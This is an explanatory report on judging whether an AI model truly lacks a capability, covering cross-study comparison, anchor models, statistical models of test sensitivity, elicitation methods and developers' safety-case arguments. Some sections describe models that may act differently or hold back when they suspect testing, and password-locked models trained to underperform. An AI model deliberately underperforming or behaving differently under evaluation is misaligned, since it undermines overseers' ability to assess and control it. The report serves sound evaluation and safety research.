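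Giving pigeons and monkeys the same procedure would have wrongly suggested that pigeons lack an ability monkeys have. In a matching task, an animal sees a sample picture and must choose which of two other pictures matches it. An animal that has learned the general rule should also succeed with new pictures. As Colombo and Scarf (2020) explain in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, monkeys passed this test, while early studies found little good evidence that pigeons could. Pigeons tend to memorise the whole arrangement of pictures. Later researchers made them peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared. They also trained them with three pictures instead of two, which raised the number of possible arrangements from four to 12 and made memorising harder. With these changes, the pigeons did as well with new pictures as monkeys did without them.

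Colombo and Scarf conclude that nonhuman vertebrates differ in how much help they need, not in whether they have such abilities. Their conclusion goes further than the evidence, because success on a few well-studied tasks doesn't show that every species could succeed on every task. They acknowledge the old objection that nobody can list every condition that might explain a failure. Dentella and colleagues raised a similar worry about language models.

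Some differences have survived, however. Leavens and colleagues accept that apes raised hearing about as much speech as children do still don't learn to speak, and they call this a true species difference. They argue that researchers should consider a species incapable of something only after extensive training has failed.

### What carries over to AI models

We can't use the 55% figure for yeast genes or the 4.61% figure for protein components to estimate how many claims about AI models are false, because genes become unrecognisable for reasons that have nothing to do with prompts or parsers.

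Brůna and colleagues' remedy does apply to AI models. An evaluator can rerun the target and reference models in one harness, with the same tasks, number of attempts and grading. This usually costs far less than retesting apes, although some long tests are expensive and developers withdraw old models. The comparison is also cleaner, because a fixed model can start every trial in the same state, while an ape gets older, remembers earlier trials and can't be raised again in a human family.

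But identical conditions guarantee less for models than for soybeans. Even the single annotation method occasionally gave different results for the same DNA. Two models differ in far more ways and may need different help, as the pigeons and monkeys did. Llama and Qwen's reversal under one shared document was an example.

An evaluator can also use the main idea of Weisman and colleagues' null model by estimating how often the test would miss the capability if the target model had it. The formula itself is harder to use because it relies on similarity scores falling quite regularly with evolutionary distance, which explained 92% of the variation in the logarithm of the score for the average yeast gene. We have no comparable measure of distance between models that would predict how well a prompt that suits one will work on another. Ecologists, who often overlook animals that are present, instead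 estimate a survey's sensitivity by repeating it.

The greatest difference is that a geneticist who doubts an absence can search the DNA. A model's weights are also a fixed record, but nobody knows how to search them for an ability to write a proof or detect a lie. Studies of internal activity, such as Macar and colleagues' work on Gemma, can show why a model gives a particular answer, but they don't provide a general test for whether it has a capability. Evaluators therefore have to rely mainly on behaviour, as ape researchers do.

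Unlike an ape, a model can be copied, so an evaluator with access to the weights can train one copy on the task and keep the original for comparison. But if the copy soon succeeds, the training may have created the ability, as may have happened with the vector that Macar and colleagues trained for Gemma. Leavens and colleagues would credit an ape with an ability it acquired through training, because children also acquire theirs through experience. For a model, whether such an ability counts depends on whether the claim is about what it can do now or what someone could train it to do.

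## How can results from different studies be made comparable?

The most reliable way to compare a target model with a reference pool is to retest all the models together instead of using their published scores, as Brůna and colleagues did with their soybean and cotton genomes. If that is impossible, an evaluator can compare two models through a third that was scored on both tests, or fit a statistical model to the whole pool. Both methods take fewer resources than retesting, but they depend on assumptions that a joint test doesn't need.

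### Testing the models together

Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service, using the same software to manage every test. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Adding a model to an existing collection of results costs much less than starting one. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800, although a leading model can cost up to $2,829 on the GAIA benchmark alone. Checking a claim about one capability can cost less, because it requires only the tasks that test that capability.

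A joint test removes study effects, but it can still suit some models better than others. In these benchmarks, the harness includes a *scaffold*, a program that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 runs from the same leaderboard, which had grown to 54 models (counting each level of reasoning effort separately) and 13 scaffolds. It estimated each benchmark's *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models themselves. The leaderboard therefore shows quite clearly which system did better, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model was the reason.

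More tasks would hardly help. With *n* tasks and *k* scaffolds, the reliability for models is

$$\frac{M}{M + T/n + S/k + E/(nk)}.$$

Here *M* is the variance of the lasting differences between models, *T* measures how much a model's relative standing depends on the task, *S* measures how much it depends on the scaffold, and *E* is everything else. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by *n*. If *S* is as large as *M*, a test with one scaffold can't exceed a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks it has, while four scaffolds raise the limit to 0.8. On Online-Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark with 300 tasks, Hardy and colleagues calculate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds.

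An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore usually run fewer tasks in more harnesses. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running 14 tasks per benchmark would rank models on agent work in general with a reliability of 0.71, and would cost $8,144 instead of more than $47,000. But 14 tasks are far too few to show that a model lacks a capability, because a model that fails all 14 could still have a success rate of 19%.

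### Comparing through an anchor model

Sometimes nobody can repeat the tests, because a developer has withdrawn the reference model or a benchmark's owner keeps the questions private. Suppose that study A tested the target, study B tested the reference model, and both tested a third model, which can serve as the *anchor model*:

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 30% | |
| Anchor model | 50% | 80% |
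| Reference model | | 60% |

The naive gap between the target and the reference model is 30 points. But the anchor also scored 30 points lower in study A, so study A probably had the harder test. The target and the reference model each scored 20 points below the anchor, and the anchored gap is

$$(30 - 50) - (60 - 80) = 0.$$

Medical researchers do the same when trials have compared each of two drugs with a placebo but not with each other. Bucher and colleagues proposed the method in *The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis* (1997) and warned against pooling the patients who took each drug and ignoring the placebo groups, which corresponds to the naive gap. *Undertaking network meta-analyses* (Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviewers, says that nobody should use that approach.

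Percentages are awkward for this calculation because an easier test can't add 30 points to a score of 95%. Statisticians therefore often use log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which have no upper or lower limit. In log-odds, the target is 0.85 below the anchor and the reference model is 0.98 below it, which puts the target 0.13 ahead of the reference model.

If each score comes from 100 independent trials, the variance of its log-odds is one divided by the number of successes plus one divided by the number of failures. The variances of the four scores add up, which gives a standard error of

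$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{30}+\tfrac{1}{70}+\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{60}+\tfrac{1}{40}+\tfrac{1}{80}+\tfrac{1}{20}} = 0.44.$$

The 95% interval for the difference in log-odds runs from −0.72 to 0.99, so the target's odds of success could be anywhere from about half to nearly three times those of the reference model. The data therefore neither show a deficit nor rule one out. If anchoring is valid here, they do rule out a deficit as large as the naive gap of 1.25.

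The choice of scale can change which model appears better. If study B's scores had been 78% for the reference model and 95% for the anchor, the target would be three percentage points worse than the reference model, but 0.83 better in log-odds. An evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results, and should prefer an anchor whose scores are well away from 0% and 100%.

Anchoring also reduces precision. Mills, Ghement and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating the Power of Indirect Comparisons*, note that an indirect comparison typically needs four times as many clinical trials as a direct one to be equally precise. Splitting the trials between the two links doubles the variance of each link's estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again.

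They also simulated comparisons between drugs whose true effects they knew. In one setting, where results varied a lot between trials and one link had only a single trial, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value 82% of the time with five trials on the other link, and only 74% of the time with 100. One can't estimate from a single trial how much results vary between trials, so the interval leaves that variation out. Adding trials on the other link narrows the interval without accounting for the missing variation. The same problem arises when an evaluator compares a new target model that has one study with a popular reference model that has dozens.

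### When the anchor misleads

The anchored gap of zero depends on the assumption that the difference between the studies affected all the models equally, so that the target would have trailed the anchor by the same amount in study B. Medical statisticians call this assumption *transitivity*. Chaimani and colleagues give the example of comparing dietary advice from doctors and nurses through trials that compared each with dietitians. If patients saw the dietitian weekly in one set of trials and monthly in the other, the dietitians aren't a common standard.

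For AI models, the anchor needs to be the same version with the same settings, which a shared name doesn't guarantee. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined submissions from 2023 to 2025 to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Three listed the same scaffold and the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. The scaffold had probably changed between the submission dates. Using this system as an anchor could introduce an error of up to 23 percentage points.

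Even an unchanged anchor can fail if a change of method affects it differently from the other models. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiments, a helpful document improved the Qwen models' accuracy and reduced Llama's. Suppose that study A had used no document and tested Qwen-32B (50.1%) and Llama (75.2%), while study B had used the document and tested Qwen-72B (88.6%) and Llama (37.9%). With Llama as the anchor, Qwen-32B would appear to be 76 points behind Qwen-72B. This is a much larger error than comparing their scores directly, which gives a gap of 38.5 points. Under the same prompt, the gap is about 5 points without the document and 19 with it.

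A second anchor helps check whether the studies differ by a fixed amount. If one anchor scored 30 points higher in study B and another scored only five points higher, the difference probably isn't fixed, unless the second anchor was already close to the maximum. If both scores changed by similar amounts, a fixed difference is more likely, but the target's score could still have changed by a different amount.

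The effect of a method can also depend on the task. Park and colleagues found that worked examples helped models with coding and pictures but did little for mathematics. An evaluator who used mathematics scores to estimate how much a study's examples had helped would therefore correct the coding scores by too little.

Medicine provides some evidence of how often indirect comparisons go wrong. *Inconsistency between direct and indirect comparisons of competing interventions* examined 112 networks of trials that allowed both direct and indirect comparisons. It detected a disagreement between the two in 14% of the networks, or 12% under a different assumption about how much results vary between trials. The true share may be higher, because indirect comparisons are often too imprecise to reveal a disagreement.

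In their example, Bucher and colleagues compared two treatments for preventing a type of pneumonia in people with HIV. The indirect comparison gave an odds ratio of 0.37, while direct trials gave a risk ratio of 0.64, a much smaller benefit. Part of this gap arises because an odds ratio lies further from 1 than the corresponding risk ratio, and the disagreement wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.11). Still, they concluded that researchers should look for direct comparisons where they can.

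*Methods for Indirect Treatment Comparison* points out that without a direct comparison, nobody can check whether the indirect one agrees with it. Rating the studies for similarity isn't an adequate substitute, because Xiong, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues (2013) found in *Overall similarity and consistency assessment scores are not sufficiently accurate* that such ratings predict disagreements poorly. Two AI studies could likewise match on every item of a reporting checklist and still affect the models differently.

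### Modelling the whole pool

Many pools contain a web of studies that overlap in a few models. A *hierarchical model* is a statistical model that can use all of them at once. It describes the log-odds that model *m* succeeds in study *s* as

$$\eta_{ms} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms},$$

where *μ* is the overall average, *α* is the model's general level, *β* is the study effect and *γ* is the model-by-method interaction. It treats all the terms of one kind as draws from a common distribution and estimates how widely they spread. Each term requires different data:

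| Term | What identifies it |
|---|---|
| Model (*α*) | Differences between models tested in the same study |
| Study (*β*) | Anchor models tested in two or more studies |
| Interaction (*γ*) | Two or more models that all took the same two or more tests, with enough trials to rule out chance |

If the target has only one study, the data show only the sum of its *α* and *γ*. A low score could mean that the target is weak or that the method didn't suit it. The hierarchical model can't separate these explanations, but it can widen the interval to allow for interactions as large as those seen among other AI models.

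In the anchored example, suppose the interactions have a standard deviation of 0.3, or about seven percentage points for a model that scores near 50%. Each of the four scores has its own interaction, so together they add 4 × 0.3² = 0.36 to the variance. The 95% interval, which ran from −0.72 to 0.99, now runs from −1.32 to 1.59 and includes even the naive gap of −1.25. More trials wouldn't solve this, because the standard error would still be 0.6 with an unlimited number of them.

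Interactions of this size seem realistic. Liu and colleagues found nine cases in which two scaffolds each ran the same two models, and the interaction was significant in six after Holm's correction. The scaffold epam-ai-run solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. Whether epam-ai-run did better than another scaffold, Agentless, depended on whether the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. The three interactions they describe in detail are 9 to 17 points, roughly what a standard deviation of 0.3 would produce. They conclude that subtracting a fixed amount for each scaffold can't recover a ranking of the models. Their data are observational, though, and some teams may have tuned their scaffold for one model.

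An equation without interactions can appear to fit such data very well. Liu and colleagues fitted this kind of equation to 20 well-connected scores and got an *R*² of 0.989, where 1 is a perfect fit. But with ten scaffolds and seven models, the equation has 16 free parameters for 20 scores, so an interaction would be hard to detect. The researchers had found only 55 of the 1,020 possible combinations of scaffold and model, partly because fewer than half of the leaderboard's entries named a single usable model.

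Hardy and colleagues used a more detailed hierarchical model, with terms for the AI model, scaffold, benchmark and task, and for many of their interactions. They could link the nine benchmarks because nine AI models had run on all of them and one scaffold had been used on eight. They warn that if two groups of results share no AI model or scaffold, the method will still produce a comparison between them, but one based on statistical assumptions, not data. They also had few repeated runs of the same AI model and scaffold on the same task, so they couldn't separate the three-way interaction between AI model, scaffold and task from chance.

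The hierarchical model's estimates seem better than simple averages. On four benchmarks left out of the analysis, its ranking agreed with the actual ranking more closely than the ranking by average score did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.46. Each comparison involved only six to 20 models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Estimating how often tests miss

Hierarchical models compare levels of performance, but a claim of unique absence is about whether a model has a capability at all. Ecologists face a similar question when they survey ponds for a rare frog. A surveyor may hear nothing at a pond where frogs live, so surveyors visit each pond several times. Results from ponds where they hear frogs on only some visits help show how often a visit misses them. An *occupancy model* uses this information to estimate separately the probability *ψ* that a pond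 has frogs and the probability *p* that a visit to a pond with frogs detects them.

An evaluator can treat models as ponds and tests as visits. Suppose that 30 models each take two different tests of a capability. Nine pass both, 12 pass exactly one, and nine pass neither. A capable model passes both with probability *p*² and exactly one with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so

$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{p^2} = \frac{12}{9},$$

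which gives *p* = 0.6. If nine models are 36% of the capable ones, there are 25 capable models in all. Only 21 passed a test, so about four of the nine that passed neither have the capability too.

The probability that a model has the capability after failing *K* tests is

$$\frac{\psi(1-p)^K}{\psi(1-p)^K + 1 - \psi}.$$

With *ψ* = 25/30, the probability that the target has the capability is 67% after one failed test, 44% after two and 5% after five. A target that has failed once is therefore still more likely than not to have it. Unlike the any-success rule, this calculation accounts for how many tests each model took.

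The basic occupancy model assumes that the capability doesn't change between tests, that the tests are independent and that they never give false positives. It also assumes that *p* is the same for every model. The last assumption is the most dangerous here, because a target can look like an exception when a test suits it badly. Suppose that each test detects the capability 90% of the time in half of the capable models and 30% of the time in the other half. An evaluator who assumed a single rate would estimate it at 75% and conclude that a capable model has only a 6% chance of failing two tests, although the chance is 49% for models in which the capability is harder to detect.

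If there are too few repeated tests to estimate *p*, an evaluator can instead equalise the search effort, as Žanko and Culina did with ecology papers. Suppose a reference model succeeded in three of its five studies. One study drawn at random would have missed the capability 40% of the time, and two would both have missed it 10% of the time. If the target has failed in one study, the evaluator should use the 40% figure. Effort also includes the number of attempts, the prompts tried and the time spent on elicitation within each study, so models tested in the same number of studies can still have received unequal effort.

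### Putting benchmarks on one scale

The target and the reference models may also have taken different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Their method, which is also behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}},$$

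where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* (here a property of the benchmark) sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. GPT-5 has an estimated capability of 2.65 and the original GPT-4 has 1.60. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, they should score about 79% and 31%.

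Like anchoring, this method requires overlap. Ho and colleagues excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, but still had only 1,324 scores for 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark. Epoch AI produced some of the scores itself with consistent methods, but others came from outside sources that often used different scaffolds for different models. The equation has no term for these differences, so they can affect a model's estimated capability.

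A more basic limitation is that a single number can't show that a model is strong overall but lacks one skill. The missing skill can show up only in the *residual*, the actual score minus the predicted one. If a model as capable as GPT-5 scored 5% on the benchmark in the example, its residual would be −74 points. But if it had good results on 20 other benchmarks, the low score would hardly change its estimated capability, so someone who saw only that estimate would miss the problem.

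Ho and colleagues found patterns in the residuals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the developers optimise for different skills. These residuals are differences of degree, and none shows that a model lacks a skill. A large negative residual could also come from an unsuitable harness or faulty grading. To rule these out, an evaluator would need to repeat the benchmark in another harness and try a different benchmark of the same skill.

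Lacking a narrow skill might not produce a noticeable residual, because Ho and colleagues used average scores rather than results on individual questions. If only 2% of a benchmark's questions require the skill, lacking it can lower the score by at most two percentage points.

Allowing several dimensions doesn't necessarily solve this. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied the factor models that psychologists use for human abilities to language models' scores. The dominant factor was largely a proxy for model size. If an evaluator labelled such a factor "reasoning", a small target model might appear to lack reasoning merely because it was small. Kearns proposes a statistical model that estimates capabilities while accounting for size. It fitted the data better than the ordinary factor models and predicted unfamiliar benchmarks better than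 methods based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

Results on individual tasks can show where to look for a missing skill. Liu and colleagues compared pairs among 16 leading SWE-bench submissions. In the median pair, the stronger system solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved, compared with 77.4% if they had solved tasks at random. A single scale therefore describes most of their successes. A missing skill would show up in the exceptions, where a weaker system solved a task and a stronger one didn't. But each submission has only one result per task, so some of these failures are probably bad luck, and an evaluator would have to rerun the tasks to find out which.

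## What would show that a model really lacks a capability?

Retesting all the models together can show that the target does worse than the others, but not that it can't do the task at all. To judge that, an evaluator has to estimate how often the test would detect the capability if the target had it, and how likely the target was to have it in the first place.

### What one failed test is worth

Suppose ten similar models have the capability, so an evaluator is 90% sure that the target has it too, or odds of nine to one. If the test never gives false positives, a null result multiplies the odds by one minus the test's sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 0.6, the odds fall to 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 to one, which still leaves a 78% chance that the target has the capability.

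| Null results | Odds that the target has the capability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 90% |
| One, sensitivity 0.6 | 3.6 | 78% |
| Two independent, sensitivity 0.6 | 1.44 | 59% |
| Three independent, sensitivity 0.6 | 0.58 | 37% |
| One, sensitivity 0.95 | 0.45 | 31% |
| Two independent, sensitivity 0.95 | 0.02 | 2% |

A null result from one test with a sensitivity of 0.95 is slightly stronger evidence that the target lacks the capability than null results from three independent tests with a sensitivity of 0.6. The starting estimate matters most when the evidence is weak. Someone who began at 50% would be at 29% after one null result from the weaker test, so two careful people could disagree about whether the target probably has the capability after seeing the same result. After two null results from the better test, both would put the chance at about 2% or lower.

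How low the probability must fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* derives a rule. If releasing a dangerous model would be *L* times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, a regulator should allow the release only when the odds that the model is dangerous are at most 1/*L*. If *L* is 100 and the probability that the model is dangerous starts at 90%, meeting this threshold takes three independent null results from the better test or eight from the weaker one.

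### Failures with a common cause

These figures for several tests hold only if the tests fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that the evaluator runs one prompt three times. The prompt suits two-thirds of the models that have the capability, and those models pass 90% of the time, while the rest never pass. A single run still has a sensitivity of 0.6. But after three failures, there is a 75% chance that the target has the capability, and a thousand failures would leave that chance unchanged, because the prompt may not suit the target. If the target failed every run of three different prompts, each run many times, the chance would fall to 25%, provided that the prompts suit models independently of one another.

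Trials are easy to overcount when a person does the testing. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, an expert who sends a model a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different expert, or at least a different random seed, and carrying nothing over from the first.

Even quite different methods can fail for the same reason if the model behaves differently whenever it thinks it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two newest models voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. A model that suspects a test won't necessarily hold back, but Anthropic says the suspicion makes the models' behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Suppose there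 is a 5% chance that a capable model would hold back in every test the evaluator could run. If the evaluator starts with a 90% probability that the model has the capability, no number of null results could lower that probability below 31%. To lower it further, the evaluator would need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as a study of its internal activity.

### Testing the test

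The evaluator can estimate a test's sensitivity by running it on *positive controls*, models she already knows have the capability. If 19 out of 20 pass, the best estimate is 95%, but the true sensitivity could be as low as 78%. In that case, one null result would leave a 66% chance that the target model has the capability, rather than 31%. To be 95% confident that the sensitivity is at least 95%, she would need to test 59 controls and have all of them pass, and few capabilities have 59 well-established examples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that developers routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them.

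A positive control can also mislead if it differs too much from the target. A prompt that works on Qwen may work badly on Llama, and an evaluator learns little from a cooperative control about how often the test would catch a target that holds back. The evaluator can therefore use the target as its own control, by using the same harness to send it questions it is known to be able to answer. GPT-OSS-120B would have failed such a check in Mukherjee and colleagues' study, because the software couldn't read most of its answers, whatever the question. This check can show that the harness works, but not that the prompt brings out the capability in question.

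*Negative controls* are models or trials in which the capability is absent, and they measure the false positive rate. This rate affects how strong the evidence is both when testers find the capability and when they don't. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* illustrates this with made-up rates that can also be applied to capabilities. Suppose a team of testers reports the capability in 90% of the models that have it and 10% of those that don't. If an evaluator is 90% confident that a model has the capability and the team reports nothing, her confidence should fall to 50%. But if the team would also have reported the capability in 85% of the models that lack it, her confidence should fall only to 86%, and five independent teams would have to report nothing before it fell to 54%. If a developer publishes only how often its testers find a capability that is present, readers can't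 tell these two cases apart.

### Capabilities hidden on purpose

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to hide a capability in a model and see which methods can find it. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues did this in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They trained language models to do badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew that each model had the capability it seemed to lack. In some models, they used a technique called circuit breaking to make the capability harder to recover. They compared several ways of recovering the capability without the password.

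Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but steering didn't, even though it alters a model's activations while it runs. In the models whose capabilities were harder to elicit, only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code. An evaluator who relied on prompts would have missed it, however many she tried, and might have reported that the models couldn't program. Combining methods also seemed to help, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have enough access.

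These results apply to capabilities that researchers had deliberately hidden. A capability that a model rarely shows because nobody has found the right prompt might be easier to recover, and one that a model conceals for its own reasons might be harder. Evaluators could partly address this limitation by hiding a known capability in a copy of the target model and checking that their methods find it before relying on a null result for the capability they care about.

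### Equal effort and a threshold set in advance

A fair comparison gives the target model as much help as the reference models, though the kind of help may differ. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes how it tries to bring out what a model can do. Its researchers may ask a model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, generate many answers and pick the best, or have several copies criticise one another. The institute says that these methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. It also cites research in which they improved performance as much as training a model with five to twenty times as much computing power would. A target tested without them could therefore easily look like an older model.

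To compare models fairly, an evaluator could give each one the same number of prompts, the same tools and the same amount of an engineer's time. The engineer would choose the best set-up for each model on practice tasks, then score the model on new ones. The institute's checklist also includes a baseline, a pilot study and a search for "egregious failures", and its researchers record both the methods that worked and those that didn't. Developers publish less than this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and found that the list of elicitation conditions was among the weakest parts of every report.

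Once the evaluator has decided how low a success rate counts as absence, she can test the model against that threshold. In the statistical tests that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, the evaluator starts by assuming that the model's success rate is at or above the threshold, rather than assuming that the model lacks the capability until it succeeds. She claims absence only if the results make her starting assumption implausible. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absence had too few trials to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

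They also propose a test that can stop early. Suppose that a 10% success rate would matter and a 1% rate would not, and that the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of error either way. A fixed test takes 61 trials, and she can claim absence if the target succeeds no more than twice. In the sequential version, she calculates after each trial how many times more likely the results are at a 1% success rate than at a 10% rate. A failure multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and a success divides it by ten. She claims absence once the ratio reaches 19, which takes 31 trials if the target fails them all. Each success means she needs about 24 more failures. If the true rate is 1%, she will need about 40 trials on average, about a third fewer than in the fixed test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report reductions of up to 40%.

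The same reasoning applies to whether a model helps people, for example to do something dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that researchers who find no significant difference run an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the effect is small enough to ignore. They choose the largest effect they could accept, say ten percentage points in either direction, and run one test against each limit. With the usual 5% error rate, both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between the limits.

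Suppose researchers decide to say that a model lacks a capability if it raises the success rate on a task by less than ten percentage points. In their study, 30% of people with access to the model complete the task, compared with 25% of those without it. With 100 people in each group, the difference isn't significant, but the 90% interval runs from −5 to +15 points, so the model might help by more than ten. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval runs from 1.7 to 8.3 points. The difference is now significant, but the researchers can conclude that it is below their threshold. Only the upper end of the interval matters for showing that a model lacks a capability. To claim that only this model lacks it, the researchers also need the reference models to score above the threshold on the same test.

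*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that when many capabilities are tested at once, strict corrections such as Bonferroni's can hide real dangers. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use Bonferroni's correction, but with the same aim of making it harder to declare a model safe by mistake. A strict correction makes danger harder to report if the test looks for a harmful effect, but makes safety harder to report if the test looks for the absence of one.

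Thresholds and limits mean little if the evaluator can adjust them after seeing the results. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that national AI safety institutes run a confidential register in which researchers record their plans in advance, since publishing the plans could reveal how to misuse a model. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations more generally.

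### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or install it?

Fine-tuning may be the most sensitive of these methods, but a success after fine-tuning is ambiguous. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the method of training doesn't settle whether the ability was already there. Good demonstrations can teach a model something it would never have produced on its own. Training by trial and reward may only make the model do more often what it could already do, especially if the developer keeps the trained model close to the original.

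*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers formal definitions meant to separate teaching from elicitation. A rough practical test is to give the same training to a negative control, a model that lacks the capability. Suppose 100 worked examples raise the target's score from zero to 60% but the control's only to 5%. The examples taught the control little, so the target probably had much of the skill already. The target might instead just learn faster, so the evaluator should also test parts of the skill that the examples didn't cover. If both models reach 60%, the examples may well have taught the skill to both.

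A failure after fine-tuning is easier to interpret than a success. If thorough training on good examples doesn't help, it's less likely that the model had the capability or that someone could easily add it. For dangerous capabilities, a success may also be clear enough to act on. When anyone can download and train a model, regulators will care much more about whether 100 examples make it dangerous than about whether it had the ability beforehand. But if users can reach the model only through the developer's service, they may never have access to an ability that fine-tuning adds.

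### How developers argue that a model can't do harm

Developers sometimes justify releasing a model by arguing that it lacks the capabilities to be dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what such an "inability argument" needs. Testers first work out how users or the AI itself could cause harm, then design simpler *proxy tasks* that any model able to carry out those harmful plans could also do. The model must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning. The developer must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out such capabilities, that the model won't acquire them while it is in use, and that the testers are about as good at finding dangerous uses as real users would be. Most of these steps concern the quality of the test, so a developer that reports only the score leaves out most of the argument.

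*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies this structure to hacking. The results should show that the AI can't make an attacker as good at the proxy tasks as someone from a more skilled tier. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments at first and, as models grew more capable, replace them with arguments that safeguards prevent harm. Anthropic has partly done this. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it can't be sure whether the model could significantly help someone with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons, so it treats the model as if it could and relies on safeguards. But it still argues that the model can't replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of these kinds.

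The evidence for that second claim is more than a null result. Anthropic describes specific weaknesses, such as poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would notice. The final model's refusals had lowered its scores in several tests, so Anthropic made those tests more sensitive by using an earlier version without safety training, though that version also occasionally refused or underperformed. The results still depended on who was testing. Two chemists rated the help they got as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it zero. Testing with only the third chemist would have suggested that the model lacked the capability.

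Some arguments that a model lacks a capability rely on comparing it with another model from the same developer. In 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that Claude Sonnet 4 didn't, and it repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet was the less capable of the two. A critic objected that being less capable than Opus doesn't show that Sonnet lacks these capabilities, because if Opus may be well past the threshold for dangerous capability, Sonnet could be past it too.

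Comparing a model with a stronger one works better when the developer has good evidence that the stronger model lacks the capability. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for new weapons. Comparing specific weaknesses is much better than comparing general ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that it was "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, but a model can be no better overall and still be much better at one dangerous task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 points out that more capable models already existed, which limits how much new danger Sonnet 5 could add but doesn't show what it can't do.

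In his July review of the Opus 5 system card, Zvi Mowshowitz thought it made sense to conclude that Opus 5 hadn't crossed a threshold if Mythos hadn't crossed it and Opus 5 was about as capable. But a comparison with the previous model repeats any mistake in that model's assessment, and a series of modest improvements can add up to a large one. By November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz was warning that Anthropic might keep dismissing each small change. He agreed that Mythos 5.2 probably hadn't crossed the threshold for new biological weapons, but he wanted Anthropic to say what result would have changed its mind. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished the task in time without the model, yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Participants also had technical problems that Anthropic traced to its products and tools and not necessarily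 to the model, so the low scores may partly reflect the software around the model.

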